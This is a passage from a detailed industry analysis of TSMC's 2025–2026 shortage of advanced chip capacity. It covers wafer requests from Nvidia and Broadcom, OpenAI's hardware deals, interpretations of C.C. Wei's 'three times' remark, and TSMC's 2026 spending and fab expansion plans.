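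Electricity and construction could cause delays even when a buyer had the money. In a quarterly filing that Roytburg describes, Nvidia warned that its customers needed data center space, energy and capital to deploy its systems, and that expanding the power supply takes several years. Nvidia also gave no assurance that its planned investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and Intel would go ahead on the expected terms, or at all.

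Some of the plans also overlapped. OpenAI was using Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft and Oracle bought, so adding the cloud companies' purchases to OpenAI's 10 gigawatts could count the same hardware twice. Anthropic was ordering TPUs while Nvidia planned to invest $10 billion in it. AI developers also kept adding suppliers, each of which might plan for the same demand. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium accelerators (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships*, 2026).

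### Why chip companies sought capacity anyway

Nvidia told investors that it must order components more than a year ahead. It therefore could not wait for every detail to be settled, and had to make many of its commitments during 2025 for systems due in the second half of 2026.

Nvidia had recently lost its place in TSMC's schedule by canceling orders for the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, after learning that the US government would not permit exports. When the government changed its position, TSMC's next available slot was at least nine months away, according to a Reuters report that Engadget cites.

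Nvidia warned in the same filing that ordering too much could also leave it with excess inventory and cancellation penalties, and said that earlier mismatches between supply and demand had significantly harmed its results. It was also replacing its designs every year, which made demand for each generation harder to predict. But while AI computing is scarce, Nvidia can sell a GPU that OpenAI doesn't want to another company. Broadcom can less easily resell a chip that it makes for one customer, so it has more reason to wait for a firm order like Anthropic's.

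For these reasons, the gigawatt totals were a poor forecast of wafer use in 2026, though they still gave suppliers good reason to ask TSMC for capacity. If even a few of the projects proceeded on schedule, the suppliers would need N3 wafers that TSMC had not planned to make. Nvidia and Broadcom also had large existing businesses that did not depend on OpenAI's new agreements.

### What became of the agreements in 2026

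Nvidia never turned the September 2025 letter into a single $100 billion investment. On 1 February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the sum had been "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Later that month Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion round that included $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon.

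The hardware plan continued in a different form. OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone*, together with the February funding, that it would use three gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models) and two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training.

In August Nvidia and OpenAI added the Ohio project. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank and OpenAI, will own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI plans to use eight gigawatts there, all of it for Nvidia hardware, and expects the first 800 megawatts by 2028. The Ohio site did not affect the wafer shortage of early 2026, because TSMC would not need to make the project's chips until much later.

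Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the project. It had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). Nvidia will pay only if OpenAI fails to meet certain obligations, although Deccan Chronicle described the $105 billion as money Nvidia would spend. The guarantee covers parts of the lease and power payments and some of the site's remaining value. It takes effect in phases from 2028 to 2030.

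Nvidia denies that this is circular financing. It says that OpenAI will pay the lease and that it could find another tenant if OpenAI left. These are fair points, but Nvidia also says that AI developers such as OpenAI are growing faster than their credit can support. Some of the demand for its GPUs therefore depends on Nvidia taking on a risk that lenders would not take without its help.

By August 2026, Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, with a possible increase to 16, but did not separate the existing commitments from the planned ones. Nvidia estimated the total opportunity at roughly $600 billion, which *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* links to the 16-gigawatt figure. The arithmetic supports that reading, since $600 billion over 16 gigawatts is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, within the range Nvidia gave for Ohio. Over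 12 gigawatts, it would be $50 billion per gigawatt, above that range.

The AMD agreement stayed closer to its original schedule. In July 2026, AMD (2026) said that OpenAI had been testing AMD's Helios systems, which are complete racks of MI455X GPUs from the MI400 generation, for several months. OpenAI expected to start bringing them online through several partners in the second half of 2026 and to speed up deployment throughout 2027. This was the first phase of the six gigawatts, so most of AMD's demand for wafers under the agreement was still to come.

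Broadcom and OpenAI presented their first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the design took nine months from start to finished manufacturing plans. Engineering samples were running AI models in the laboratory, and the companies planned an initial deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that Broadcom expected the first commercial use at Microsoft and other partners. Because the chips were still samples in June, Jalapeño could account for only a small part of the 10 gigawatts in 2026.

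OpenAI had changed its overall plans but not shrunk them. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI* put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion for about 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI had ended some European projects in its Stargate data center program while expanding in the United States. TechRepublic expected that OpenAI might still reduce or renegotiate some of the commitments.

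## The requests and TSMC's answers, October 2025 to January 2026

In November 2025 the chief executives of Nvidia and Broadcom publicly asked TSMC for more wafers, Jensen Huang at a TSMC sports day and Hock Tan at an awards dinner. C.C. Wei had been telling investors since the summer that TSMC did not have enough capacity. In January 2026 The Information reported that TSMC had privately told both companies the same thing.

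### The October earnings call

On TSMC's earnings call of 16 October, three days after OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement, Wei told analysts that AI demand was even stronger than it had seemed in July. He called the current numbers "insane". He said both front-end capacity (wafers) and back-end capacity (packaging) were "very tight" for everything related to AI. Cloud companies were already asking TSMC for capacity directly.

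Wei said several times that TSMC was working to narrow the gap between supply and demand, but he never said how large the gap was. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked how much CoWoS packaging capacity TSMC would add in 2026, Wei put off the answer until the new year. He also put off a new growth forecast, saying only that AI accelerator revenue would grow a little faster than the 45 percent a year TSMC had predicted.

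Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs doubted that such growth would be enough, because the number of tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write, was rising much faster than TSMC's sales. Wei agreed that token use was growing faster, but he expected newer nodes and better chip designs to make up the difference by letting each chip process more tokens. If token use tripled in a year while TSMC's AI sales grew by 45 percent, each dollar of chips would have to process roughly twice as many tokens. If efficiency improved more slowly, cloud companies would need more wafers than TSMC had forecast.

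TSMC raised the bottom of its 2025 spending range from $38 billion to $40 billion and left the top at $42 billion. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said a company of TSMC's size was unlikely to increase spending suddenly in any one year. Customers who wanted a large increase in capacity therefore had a reason to ask for it before TSMC set its 2026 budget in January.

### Jensen Huang's visit in November

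Jensen Huang arrived in Taiwan on Friday 7 November. He visited TSMC's N3 fab in Tainan, and on Saturday he spoke at the company's annual sports day in Hsinchu, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Wei told reporters there that Huang had "asked for wafers" but said the number was confidential, Wen-Yee Lee reported for Reuters.

The Information later described a similar exchange, in which Wei told reporters in November that Huang had come to ask for more chips, and Huang, standing next to him, answered "Yes!" This very probably happened at the sports day. Huang returned to Taiwan on 27 November, but *Jensen Huang says Nvidia must run very fast* (Chen and Chen, 2025) connects that trip with a visit to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, and with business at the server maker Quanta.

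Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang asks TSMC for More Wafers* attributes the statement to Huang, who also said that demand was growing month by month. Whoever spoke first, both men confirmed the request in public, so the evidence doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

Huang did not say which node he wanted the wafers for. He talked to reporters mainly about Blackwell, which TSMC makes on an N5-family process, and pointed out that each system contained Nvidia's CPUs and network chips as well as its GPUs. But he had also seen Blackwell's N3-based successor, Rubin, on the production line, so his request may have covered both nodes.

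N3 capacity was probably harder to get. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 12 New Advanced Process and Packaging Fabs in Taiwan* cites a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times that N3 capacity was so tight that TSMC needed to expand it.

Huang also told reporters that TSMC was doing "a very good job supporting us on wafers". That would have been an odd thing to say if TSMC had just refused to help. But it doesn't show that Nvidia was satisfied, because a customer who wants a larger allocation has good reason to praise its supplier.

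Nvidia needed more memory chips and other supplies as well as more wafers. Huang expected shortages of "different things" as the business grew, and SK Hynix had said the week before that it had sold its entire 2026 output of memory chips. But Huang was confident about memory because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had all expanded to support Nvidia.

### The awards dinner in San Jose

On 20 November, Wei and his predecessor as chairman, Mark Liu, received the Robert N. Noyce Award in San Jose, California. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the American chip industry, gives the award every year. Earlier winners include Lisa Su of AMD and Jensen Huang, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

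Sources differ on who presented the award. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025) names Su. But Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, writes that Hock Tan of Broadcom presented it and that Su joined Wei and Liu afterwards for a conversation on stage. Hutcheson's account is more detailed, and Tom's Hardware probably confused the presentation with the conversation.

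Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, ended his presentation by addressing the two winners by name and adding, "Just give us more wafers". The audience laughed loudly. Tan was joking and gave no quantity or product, but he had asked TSMC for more supply in front of much of the industry. Eight weeks later, The Information reported that Broadcom had been asking repeatedly in private.

Wei also joked about the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that capacity was "not enough, not enough, still not enough" and that he had thought of wearing a "No more wafers" T-shirt. Hutcheson reports that Wei also expressed concern that the AI market was overheated. Wei could be short of wafers in 2025 and still worry that demand would fall before a new fab opened in 2028 or later.

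### When Wei said "three times"

The best-known figure for the shortage comes from the same evening, when, according to press reports, Wei said TSMC's advanced capacity was short by a factor of about three. Later articles gave a different setting for the remark. In January 2026, for example, TechSpot wrote that Wei had "recently told investors" that capacity was only a third of demand.

The factor of three isn't in the transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, though a reader might reasonably date the figure to that call because it was the most recent one at that point. Wei spoke there only of a gap that TSMC was trying to narrow. The opening of The Information's article, which carries the news about Nvidia and Broadcom, doesn't mention the figure either.

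The articles that name an occasion all place the remark at the SIA dinner, so November is the best-supported date. They include an article in Tom's Hardware; TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 2-nm Boost in Taiwan with Three New Fabs* (2025), which cites the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times; and Zuhair's *TSMC’s CEO Admits Chip Production Is “Insufficient”*, on the technology site Wccftech. Wei was speaking to chip executives at a celebration rather than on an earnings call, where analysts could have asked him what he meant.

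His exact words are less certain. The Taipei Times quotes Wei thanking his colleagues and reports nothing about capacity, and Hutcheson's account of the dinner doesn't include the figure either. The other articles give the figure in forms that differ considerably in meaning.

### What "three times" could mean

TrendForce reports that demand exceeded capacity by three times. Most people would take this to mean that customers wanted 300 wafers for every 100 TSMC could make, so TSMC could fill a third of the demand. TechSpot also understood it this way. Tom's Hardware writes that capacity was "three times short", which literally means that the shortfall was three times as large as capacity. Customers would then want 400 wafers for every 100 TSMC could make, and TSMC could fill only a quarter of the demand. Zuhair uses both forms, one in the headline and one in the text.

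Wei also didn't say whether he meant all advanced nodes or only the newest ones, which AI companies wanted most.

TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $33.1 billion. N3 brought in 23 percent of wafer revenue, and all advanced nodes together brought in 74 percent. The table assumes that about $29 billion of the total came from wafers and the rest from packaging and other services. It values the unmet demand at the same prices.

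| Nodes included | Actual sales in the quarter | Unmet demand if customers wanted three times capacity | Unmet demand if the shortfall was three times capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 only | $6.7 billion | $13 billion | $20 billion |
| All advanced nodes | $21 billion | $43 billion | $64 billion |

The largest figure is almost five times the smallest and nearly twice what TSMC earned from all its customers that quarter, which makes the broadest reading hard to believe. N2 is missing from the table because TSMC did not expect to start volume production until the fourth quarter.

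Even under the narrowest reading, the requests are too large to be orders for a single year. Research by Chiam and colleagues implies that TSMC will produce about 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026 and that each gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers. If customers wanted three times the 2026 output, the missing 2.2 million wafers would be enough for 40 gigawatts. The data centers would cost $2 trillion at Wei's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. On the October call, Lu had put AI infrastructure spending for all of 2025 at about $600 billion.

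Customers could not have paid for that much hardware in a year, so Wei was probably not describing firm orders for 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that he was comparing capacity with what major customers planned to consume. Such plans can cover several years, and companies can drop them at little cost. The 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreements, for example, were mostly for 2027 and later. If Wei compared several years of plans with one year of output, the shortage in any single year was much less than threefold. He may also have been exaggerating for effect, as he did with the T-shirt.

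### How a shortage inflates requests

Requests can also exceed what customers need. Suppose three customers each need 100 wafers and a foundry can make 200 in total, so real demand is 1.5 times capacity. If the foundry fills the same fraction of every request, each customer gets about 67 wafers.

One customer could get more by exaggerating its request. If it asked for 150 wafers while the others asked for 100 each, it would get 86 and they would get 57 each. The others would soon do the same. The next table shows what happens if all three customers increase their requests to compensate for the fraction they received last time.

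| Round | Each customer requests | Total requests | Requests divided by capacity | Each customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1.5 | 67 |
| 2 | 150 | 450 | 2.25 | 67 |
| 3 | 225 | 675 | 3.4 | 67 |

By the third round, requests are more than three times capacity, although no customer needs or receives more than it did at the start. In general, if real demand is $k$ times capacity, requests in round $m$ are $k^m$ times capacity, so they keep rising as long as the shortage lasts.

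Real customers have more reason to be careful, since non-cancellable orders and deposits make exaggeration risky and TSMC checks their forecasts against its own. But these safeguards work better for signed orders than for conversations about future capacity. If Wei's figure came from adding up such conversations, it is best read as an upper limit on demand.

On TSMC's October call, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked whether customers were building up stocks, especially in consumer electronics. Wei answered that inventories had returned to a healthy seasonal level. This was good evidence that customers were not hoarding finished chips, but it could not show whether they were exaggerating their requests for chips TSMC had yet to make.

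### The Information's report of 14 January

The Information published Qianer Liu's report on 14 January 2026, the day before TSMC announced its results and 2026 spending plan. Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM) can't make AI chips fast enough* (2026) summarized the report's main points for traders that afternoon.

Liu's evidence for Nvidia's request is the public exchange between Wei and Huang in November. For Broadcom's, Liu relied on two people with direct knowledge of the discussions, who said that Broadcom had repeatedly asked TSMC for more production capacity in recent months. They also said that TSMC had told both companies it could not give them as much capacity as they wanted.

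Two people with direct knowledge of the discussions are a good source for what the companies told each other, much better than an analyst's estimate, but Liu does not identify them or their employers. They may have had a motive for talking, though that would not make their account false. Someone at Broadcom or Nvidia might want to put public pressure on TSMC to build more fabs, and someone at TSMC might want investors to know how strong demand was.

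Other evidence supports what Liu's sources said about Broadcom. Tan's joke in November is the closest thing to a public confirmation of Broadcom's request. The timing also fits Broadcom's TPU orders. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Chiam and colleagues work, says it saw "massive upward revisions" to Broadcom's TPU orders for 2026 in early August 2025 and told its clients about them. The firm published this claim only later, in an article advertising its forecasts, but Anthropic's orders for $21 billion of TPU systems confirmed that demand had risen sharply. Broadcom would have needed to ask TSMC for more capacity at about the time Liu's sources said it did.

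In March 2026 Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, told Reuters that TSMC was approaching its capacity limits, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026). He did not describe Broadcom's own negotiations. Broadcom had few alternatives to TSMC. Citing the company's quarterly filing, BTW Media reports that TSMC made about 95 percent of the wafers Broadcom obtained from contract manufacturers in the first half of its 2026 financial year. Broadcom warned investors in the same filing that TSMC could prioritize other customers or raise its prices.

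TSMC could offer more capacity only in later years. In October, Wei said TSMC was speeding up its expansion in Arizona and was close to securing a second large piece of land there. In November, according to TrendForce, Liberty Times reported that TSMC might invest in as many as 12 new wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan during 2026. A second Liberty Times report, which TrendForce also relayed, described three additional N2 fabs costing about 900 billion New Taiwan dollars in total. Construction could start in 2026 at the earliest. According to Liu, the additional facilities in Arizona would also not open for years.

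### What the companies did not disclose

None of Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC has published the size of the requests, so we don't know how much TSMC refused. Suppose a customer with an allocation of 100,000 wafers asks for 150,000 and gets 120,000. TSMC has refused 30,000 wafers, but it has also raised the allocation by a fifth. The statement that TSMC could not give the customer as much as it wanted would be true in this case, and also if the customer had received 149,000 wafers or no increase at all.

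The nodes Nvidia and Broadcom requested are also unknown. N3 is the most likely, since Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUs both needed it in 2026. But Nvidia was still selling large numbers of Blackwell GPUs, which were made on N5 lines. TSMC was converting some of those lines to N3, so more wafers for Rubin could have meant fewer for Blackwell.

Liu wrote about "production capacity", which could mean wafers, packaging or both. The difference matters because outside companies can take on packaging work but not N3 wafer production. In October, TSMC told analysts that a packaging company was building a plant in Arizona that would open before TSMC's own packaging fabs there.

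Finally, nobody has said when Nvidia and Broadcom wanted the chips. An N3 wafer spends about four months in the fab, so one started on the day of TSMC's sports event would have been ready in March 2026 and would still have needed packaging. If the companies wanted deliveries in early 2026, TSMC could help only by taking wafers from another customer, and a refusal would mostly reflect fabs it had not built in 2023 and 2024. TSMC still had time to build fabs for deliveries in 2028 or 2029, so refusing those would be a decision about how much risk to take now.

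### How other outlets changed the story

Several articles made TSMC's answer sound more final than it was. TechSpot wrote that TSMC had to say "no" to Nvidia and Broadcom. The headline of Jain (2026), *TSMC Says 'No More' To Nvidia*, suggested that Nvidia would get no further wafers, but the article correctly said that TSMC could not provide as much as the two companies wanted. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC’s capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung*, also described TSMC's answer accurately.

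TSMC was selling more N3 wafers while telling customers that it could not meet all their requests, so a flat refusal seems unlikely. According to TSMC, N3 rose from 23 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 28 percent in the fourth. Total revenue also rose, so N3 revenue grew by about a fifth or more. Phone chips may account for much of this growth, and TSMC does not publish how much each customer received.

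TechSpot also described TSMC's most advanced production lines as "operating at only a third of the demand", meaning that they produced a third of what customers wanted. The lines were already full.

### Did Google cut its TPU target?

In *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth*, Duprey writes that Google reduced its 2026 target for TPU production from about 4 million to 3 million because it could not get enough CoWoS packaging. Duprey, who writes about stocks for 24/7 Wall St., attributes this to the Korea Economic Daily. Nvidia, meanwhile, had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027.

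Packaging may have limited TPU production. In December 2025, Liu and Chen's *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production* reported for DIGITIMES that both packaging and memory were constraints. According to Zuhair's *Google’s TPUs May Deliver ‘Impressive’ Performance*, the Taiwanese firm Fubon Research also cited CoWoS when it predicted that Google would ship fewer TPUs in 2026 than other analysts expected. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the total, which would have left fewer than 850,000 for Broadcom, AMD and all other customers.

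The claim that Google cut its own target is much weaker. Google has not published a production target. Peddie writes in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that outside observers had raised their production forecasts for 2026 from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million. The Korea Economic Daily may have treated the 4 million forecast as Google's plan. If so, a figure of 3 million would mean that analysts had raised their forecasts too far, and Google would still be making 50 percent more TPUs than they first expected.

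Zuhair's explanation for Google's difficulty is also doubtful. Zuhair describes Google as a relative newcomer to volume manufacturing, at the end of TSMC's queue behind Apple and Nvidia. But Google orders through Broadcom, a large and established TSMC customer, and Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production on N3 before Nvidia's accelerators moved there. A simpler explanation is that TPU demand rose very quickly in the second half of 2025, after Nvidia had reserved much of the packaging capacity for 2026.

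The report makes it more likely that Broadcom was asking for packaging as well as wafers. A million TPUs would need about 73,000 N3 wafers, around 7 percent of the node's estimated output in 2026. Without more CoWoS capacity, those wafers would only have added to Broadcom's stock of unpackaged dies.

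## TSMC's expansion plan of 15 January 2026

On 15 January 2026, the day after The Information's report, TSMC announced that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on fabs and equipment that year. The upper figure was a record, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC plans record capital spending on strong AI demand* (2026). Most of the money would add to output only in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC planned to get more wafers from its existing fabs.

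### The budget

The midpoint of the range, $54 billion, was 32 percent above the $40.9 billion that TSMC spent in 2025. Investors had expected $48 billion to $50 billion, according to Dolphin Research.

| Purpose | 2025 spending (US$ billion) | 2026 budget (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nodes | about 29 | 36–45 |
| Specialty processes | 4–8 | 5–6 |
| Packaging, testing, mask making and other | 4–8 | 5–11 |

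The amounts in the table come from applying the percentages that TSMC gave for each purpose to its total spending.

In October Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, had told analysts that spending by a company of TSMC's size was "unlikely to suddenly grow up significantly in any given year". Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan replied as though Huang had said that spending was unlikely to drop, but The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) also records Huang as referring to an increase. His remark was already hard to reconcile with TSMC's accounts, since spending rose 37 percent in 2025, and in January he announced another increase of 27 to 37 percent.

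The new budget rose in step with TSMC's sales. The company expected revenue to grow by close to 30 percent in 2026, to about $159 billion, so it would spend about 34 percent of revenue, the same share as in 2025.

Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether TSMC could spend $200 billion over the next three years. Huang said only that the total would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion spent over the previous three. To reach $200 billion, TSMC would have to spend an average of $73 billion a year in 2027 and 2028.

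### What the cloud companies told Wei

TSMC also raised its forecast for annual growth in AI accelerator revenue between 2024 and 2029 from about 45 percent to a rate approaching the mid-to-high 50s. Over five years, growth of 45 percent a year multiplies revenue by 6.4, and growth of 57 percent multiplies it by 9.5. Accelerators brought in about 15 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or $13.5 billion, so the forecast for 2029 rose from about $87 billion to about $129 billion. The higher figure would be nearly half of TSMC's revenue if the company as a whole grew by 25 percent a year, as it also predicted.

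Hariharan asked C.C. Wei, the chief executive, whether AI was in a bubble. Wei said he was "very nervous" about the question too, because investing so much carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow, and one said it had helped its social media business attract more users. Wei also checked the companies' finances and concluded that they were "very rich". The Reuters commentary *AI bull case gets its biggest booster* described his findings as the kind of validation optimistic AI investors had been waiting for.

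Wei's checks were good evidence that the largest buyers wanted chips in 2026 and could pay for them, but weaker evidence about 2028 and 2029, when the new fabs would open. A cloud company that wants more supply has an incentive to show a supplier its most encouraging results, and Wei did not say that any of these companies had promised to pay for capacity it might not use. Their wealth also did not show whether OpenAI, which was unprofitable, could pay for its own plans. When Hariharan asked how long the good years could last, Wei said, "I do not know", although he thought AI demand looked endless.

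Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC accounted for the electricity that data centers need. Wei said he had asked a cloud company, which told him it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier. The cloud company said TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and told him not to worry about anything else. Wei had also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far.

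This can be reconciled with what Wei told analysts in July 2025, that data centers were running into limits on electricity. A data center with a fixed power supply can do more work with efficient chips, even if its owner has spare power at other sites. But Wei's example was a company that had planned unusually far ahead, and newer AI developers had not had five or six years to prepare. Nvidia had also warned investors that power and data center space could delay its customers.

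Wei said he was more worried about electricity in Taiwan, where TSMC would build most of its new capacity. Taiwan's economy ministry replied that there was no need to worry, citing its projections for 2032 without giving figures, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production in 2nd half* (2026).

### Why the budget could not meet the requests

Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the new spending would bring supply and demand closer to balance in 2027. Wei said the spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC was building for 2028 and 2029, when he expected capacity to increase significantly and hoped the gap would narrow.

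TSMC could still increase output in 2026 because it had paid for new capacity in earlier years. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) estimated that N3 capacity passed 150,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 180,000 to 200,000 a year later. Most of the increase would come from two sections, or phases, of Fab 18 in Tainan that TSMC was already equipping. The newsletter took these figures from one expert interviewed by the research company Third Bridge. TrendForce later relayed a similar estimate of 150,000 a month in the first half of 2026 and 180,000 early in the fourth quarter.

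These estimates imply that TSMC would make at least 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026. The smartphone share in the study by Chiam and colleagues implies a much lower figure, 1.1 million, but that was a minimum. Capacity estimates also do not allow for every interruption in production.

More money could not have brought the later capacity forward much. Simpson also asked whether TSMC was short of engineers, but Wei did not answer that part of the question. Global Semi Research's expert thought it was, and expected three further N3 phases to wait until 2028 because TSMC lacked the staff to start them while also expanding N2.

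### More wafers from existing fabs

Wei said TSMC would focus on productivity in 2026 and 2027. It had three ways to make more N3 wafers before new fabs opened, and it was closing old production lines to make room for new ones.

TSMC can make more wafers without new equipment by reducing the time its machines spend waiting for wafers, being cleaned or having their settings checked. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, which covers TSMC's presentations at its 2026 technology symposium, reports that the company used mathematical scheduling to keep machines busy. TSMC also used AI to choose machine settings and to decide when a processing chamber needed cleaning. Better analysis of test data cut the time needed to approve a new machine for production by more than 20 percent.

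A line can exceed 100 percent of its stated capacity this way because stated capacity allows for some lost time. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to exceed 100 percent.

The gains are valuable but small. Wei said AI had improved productivity in TSMC's fabs by 1 or 2 percent, at no extra cost. A line making 150,000 wafers a month would gain 18,000 to 36,000 wafers a year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems requires 55,000 wafers, so the extra output would supply about a third to two-thirds of a gigawatt.

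Much of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity is at Fab 18, so TSMC can often convert an N5 line to N3 without moving machines to another site. The few tools that the two nodes don't share still have to come from equipment makers, and each conversion leaves fewer N5 wafers for chips such as Blackwell.

TSMC was also making room for N3 in an older fab, according to Global Semi Research. Fab 15B in central Taiwan made 5-, 6- and 7-nanometer chips and had long used only about 70 percent of its capacity. Within a year, TSMC planned to install enough N3 machines there to make 25,000 wafers a month, using the existing cleanroom and staff. That would be 300,000 wafers a year, far more than productivity improvements could provide. If the estimate is right, this was the most important of the short-term measures, but most of the benefit would come after 2026.

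TSMC can free space and machines in an N3 fab for more wafers by moving some of the later process steps to another fab. It builds the transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring, and some of the later steps need less advanced equipment. Huang said that TSMC was making more flexible use of capacity across its N7, N5 and N3 nodes. Global Semi Research reports that Fab 15B took over some later process steps because N5 and N3 share equipment for them.

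This works only while the other fab has spare capacity. Fab 15B was full by the end of 2025, partly because of the work it had taken over and partly because orders for 6- and 7-nanometer chips had recovered. It would also need some of its space for the new N3 machines.

TSMC was reducing production on 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, which are smaller than the 12-inch (300-millimeter) wafers that advanced fabs use. Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked about reports in Taiwan that TSMC would convert these lines to advanced packaging. Wei confirmed the reductions and said that TSMC was using its resources more flexibly, but he did not say what would replace the old lines. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* reports that they made room for leading-edge capacity. TSMC normally keeps old fabs open because it has already paid for their machines and can run them very profitably.

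### New fabs and their dates

TSMC was also building or converting fab phases faster, at nine a year in 2025 and 2026 compared with an average of four in earlier years, according to Tom's Hardware. The table shows the status in early 2026 of the main sites for advanced chips, excluding the existing N3 fabs.

| Site | Node | Progress | Expected volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | First fabs in production, others under construction | Since late 2025, with more phases through 2027 |
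| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Building complete, machines due in 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction | Later in the decade |
| Arizona, fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Applying for permits | No date given |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | N3, changed in February 2026 | Under construction | 2028 |

Most of the new capacity in Taiwan was for N2. TSMC expected all five of its N2 fabs in Kaohsiung to be fully operational by the end of 2027, according to a Liberty Times report relayed by SemiWiki. More N2 capacity could help N3 customers, because phone companies that moved their new chips to N2 would need fewer N3 wafers.

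TSMC originally planned to start production at Arizona's second fab in 2028, but moved the date forward because, Wei said, American customers wanted more chips from the US site. The transcript of the call shows that the machines due in 2026 were for the second fab, although Focus Taiwan reported that they were for the third. TSMC had also bought a second large piece of land nearby and was applying for permits for its first packaging fab there. Until packaging plants opened in Arizona, it had to send finished wafers back to Taiwan.

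TSMC had reasons besides demand to build in the United States. It had pledged to invest $165 billion there, and Taiwan was negotiating for lower US tariffs. According to Focus Taiwan, the New York Times reported that TSMC would commit to at least five more fabs as part of the talks. *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits* (Qin, 2026) explained that some investors worried about the cost of the American expansion. Huang expected the overseas fabs to lower TSMC's gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. A dollar of the budget therefore bought less capacity in Arizona than in Taiwan, and Wei said that TSMC could expand fastest in Taiwan.

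The plan for Kumamoto changed several times. TSMC had intended to make 6- and 7-nanometer chips at its second fab there, mainly for Japanese customers. Nikkei then reported that TSMC might switch to 4 nanometers. On 22 December, TrendForce's *TSMC's Bold Pivot* (2025) relayed a report from the Taiwanese magazine Mirror Media that the fab would go straight to 2 nanometers. TSMC declined to comment. In October, Wei had said the fab's schedule would depend on customers' needs, and on the January call he said its technology would too.

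On 5 February Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the fab would make 3-nanometer chips because of growing AI demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan* (2026). The Yomiuri newspaper put the investment at $17 billion, up from $12.2 billion under the earlier plan, but TSMC would not confirm the figure, SemiWiki reports. On 10 February the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said his ministry still had to ask TSMC for the amount and the starting date. The Japanese government had set aside up to 732 billion yen for the original plan, as a reporter noted in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026).

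According to a Taiwanese government filing at the end of March, TSMC would install the machines and begin mass production in 2028 (Lee, 2026, *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production launch in Japan in 2028*). The filing gave a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month (Business Recorder, 2026), about a tenth of the estimated N3 capacity in Taiwan at the end of 2025. By 2028 the largest customers would probably have moved their newest designs to N2. TrendForce expected the Kumamoto plant to take over older N3 orders and serve as a backup for Fab 18.

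Arizona's second fab and possibly one new phase in Tainan were therefore the only new buildings that could supply N3 wafers before 2028. Global Semi Research expected the Tainan phase to start production in late June 2027 at the earliest and to take a year to reach 25,000 wafers a month. In October Wei had said that new buildings would go to N2, so using the Tainan phase for N3 would be a change of plan, which he did not announce on the January call.

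### The dispute over TSMC's caution

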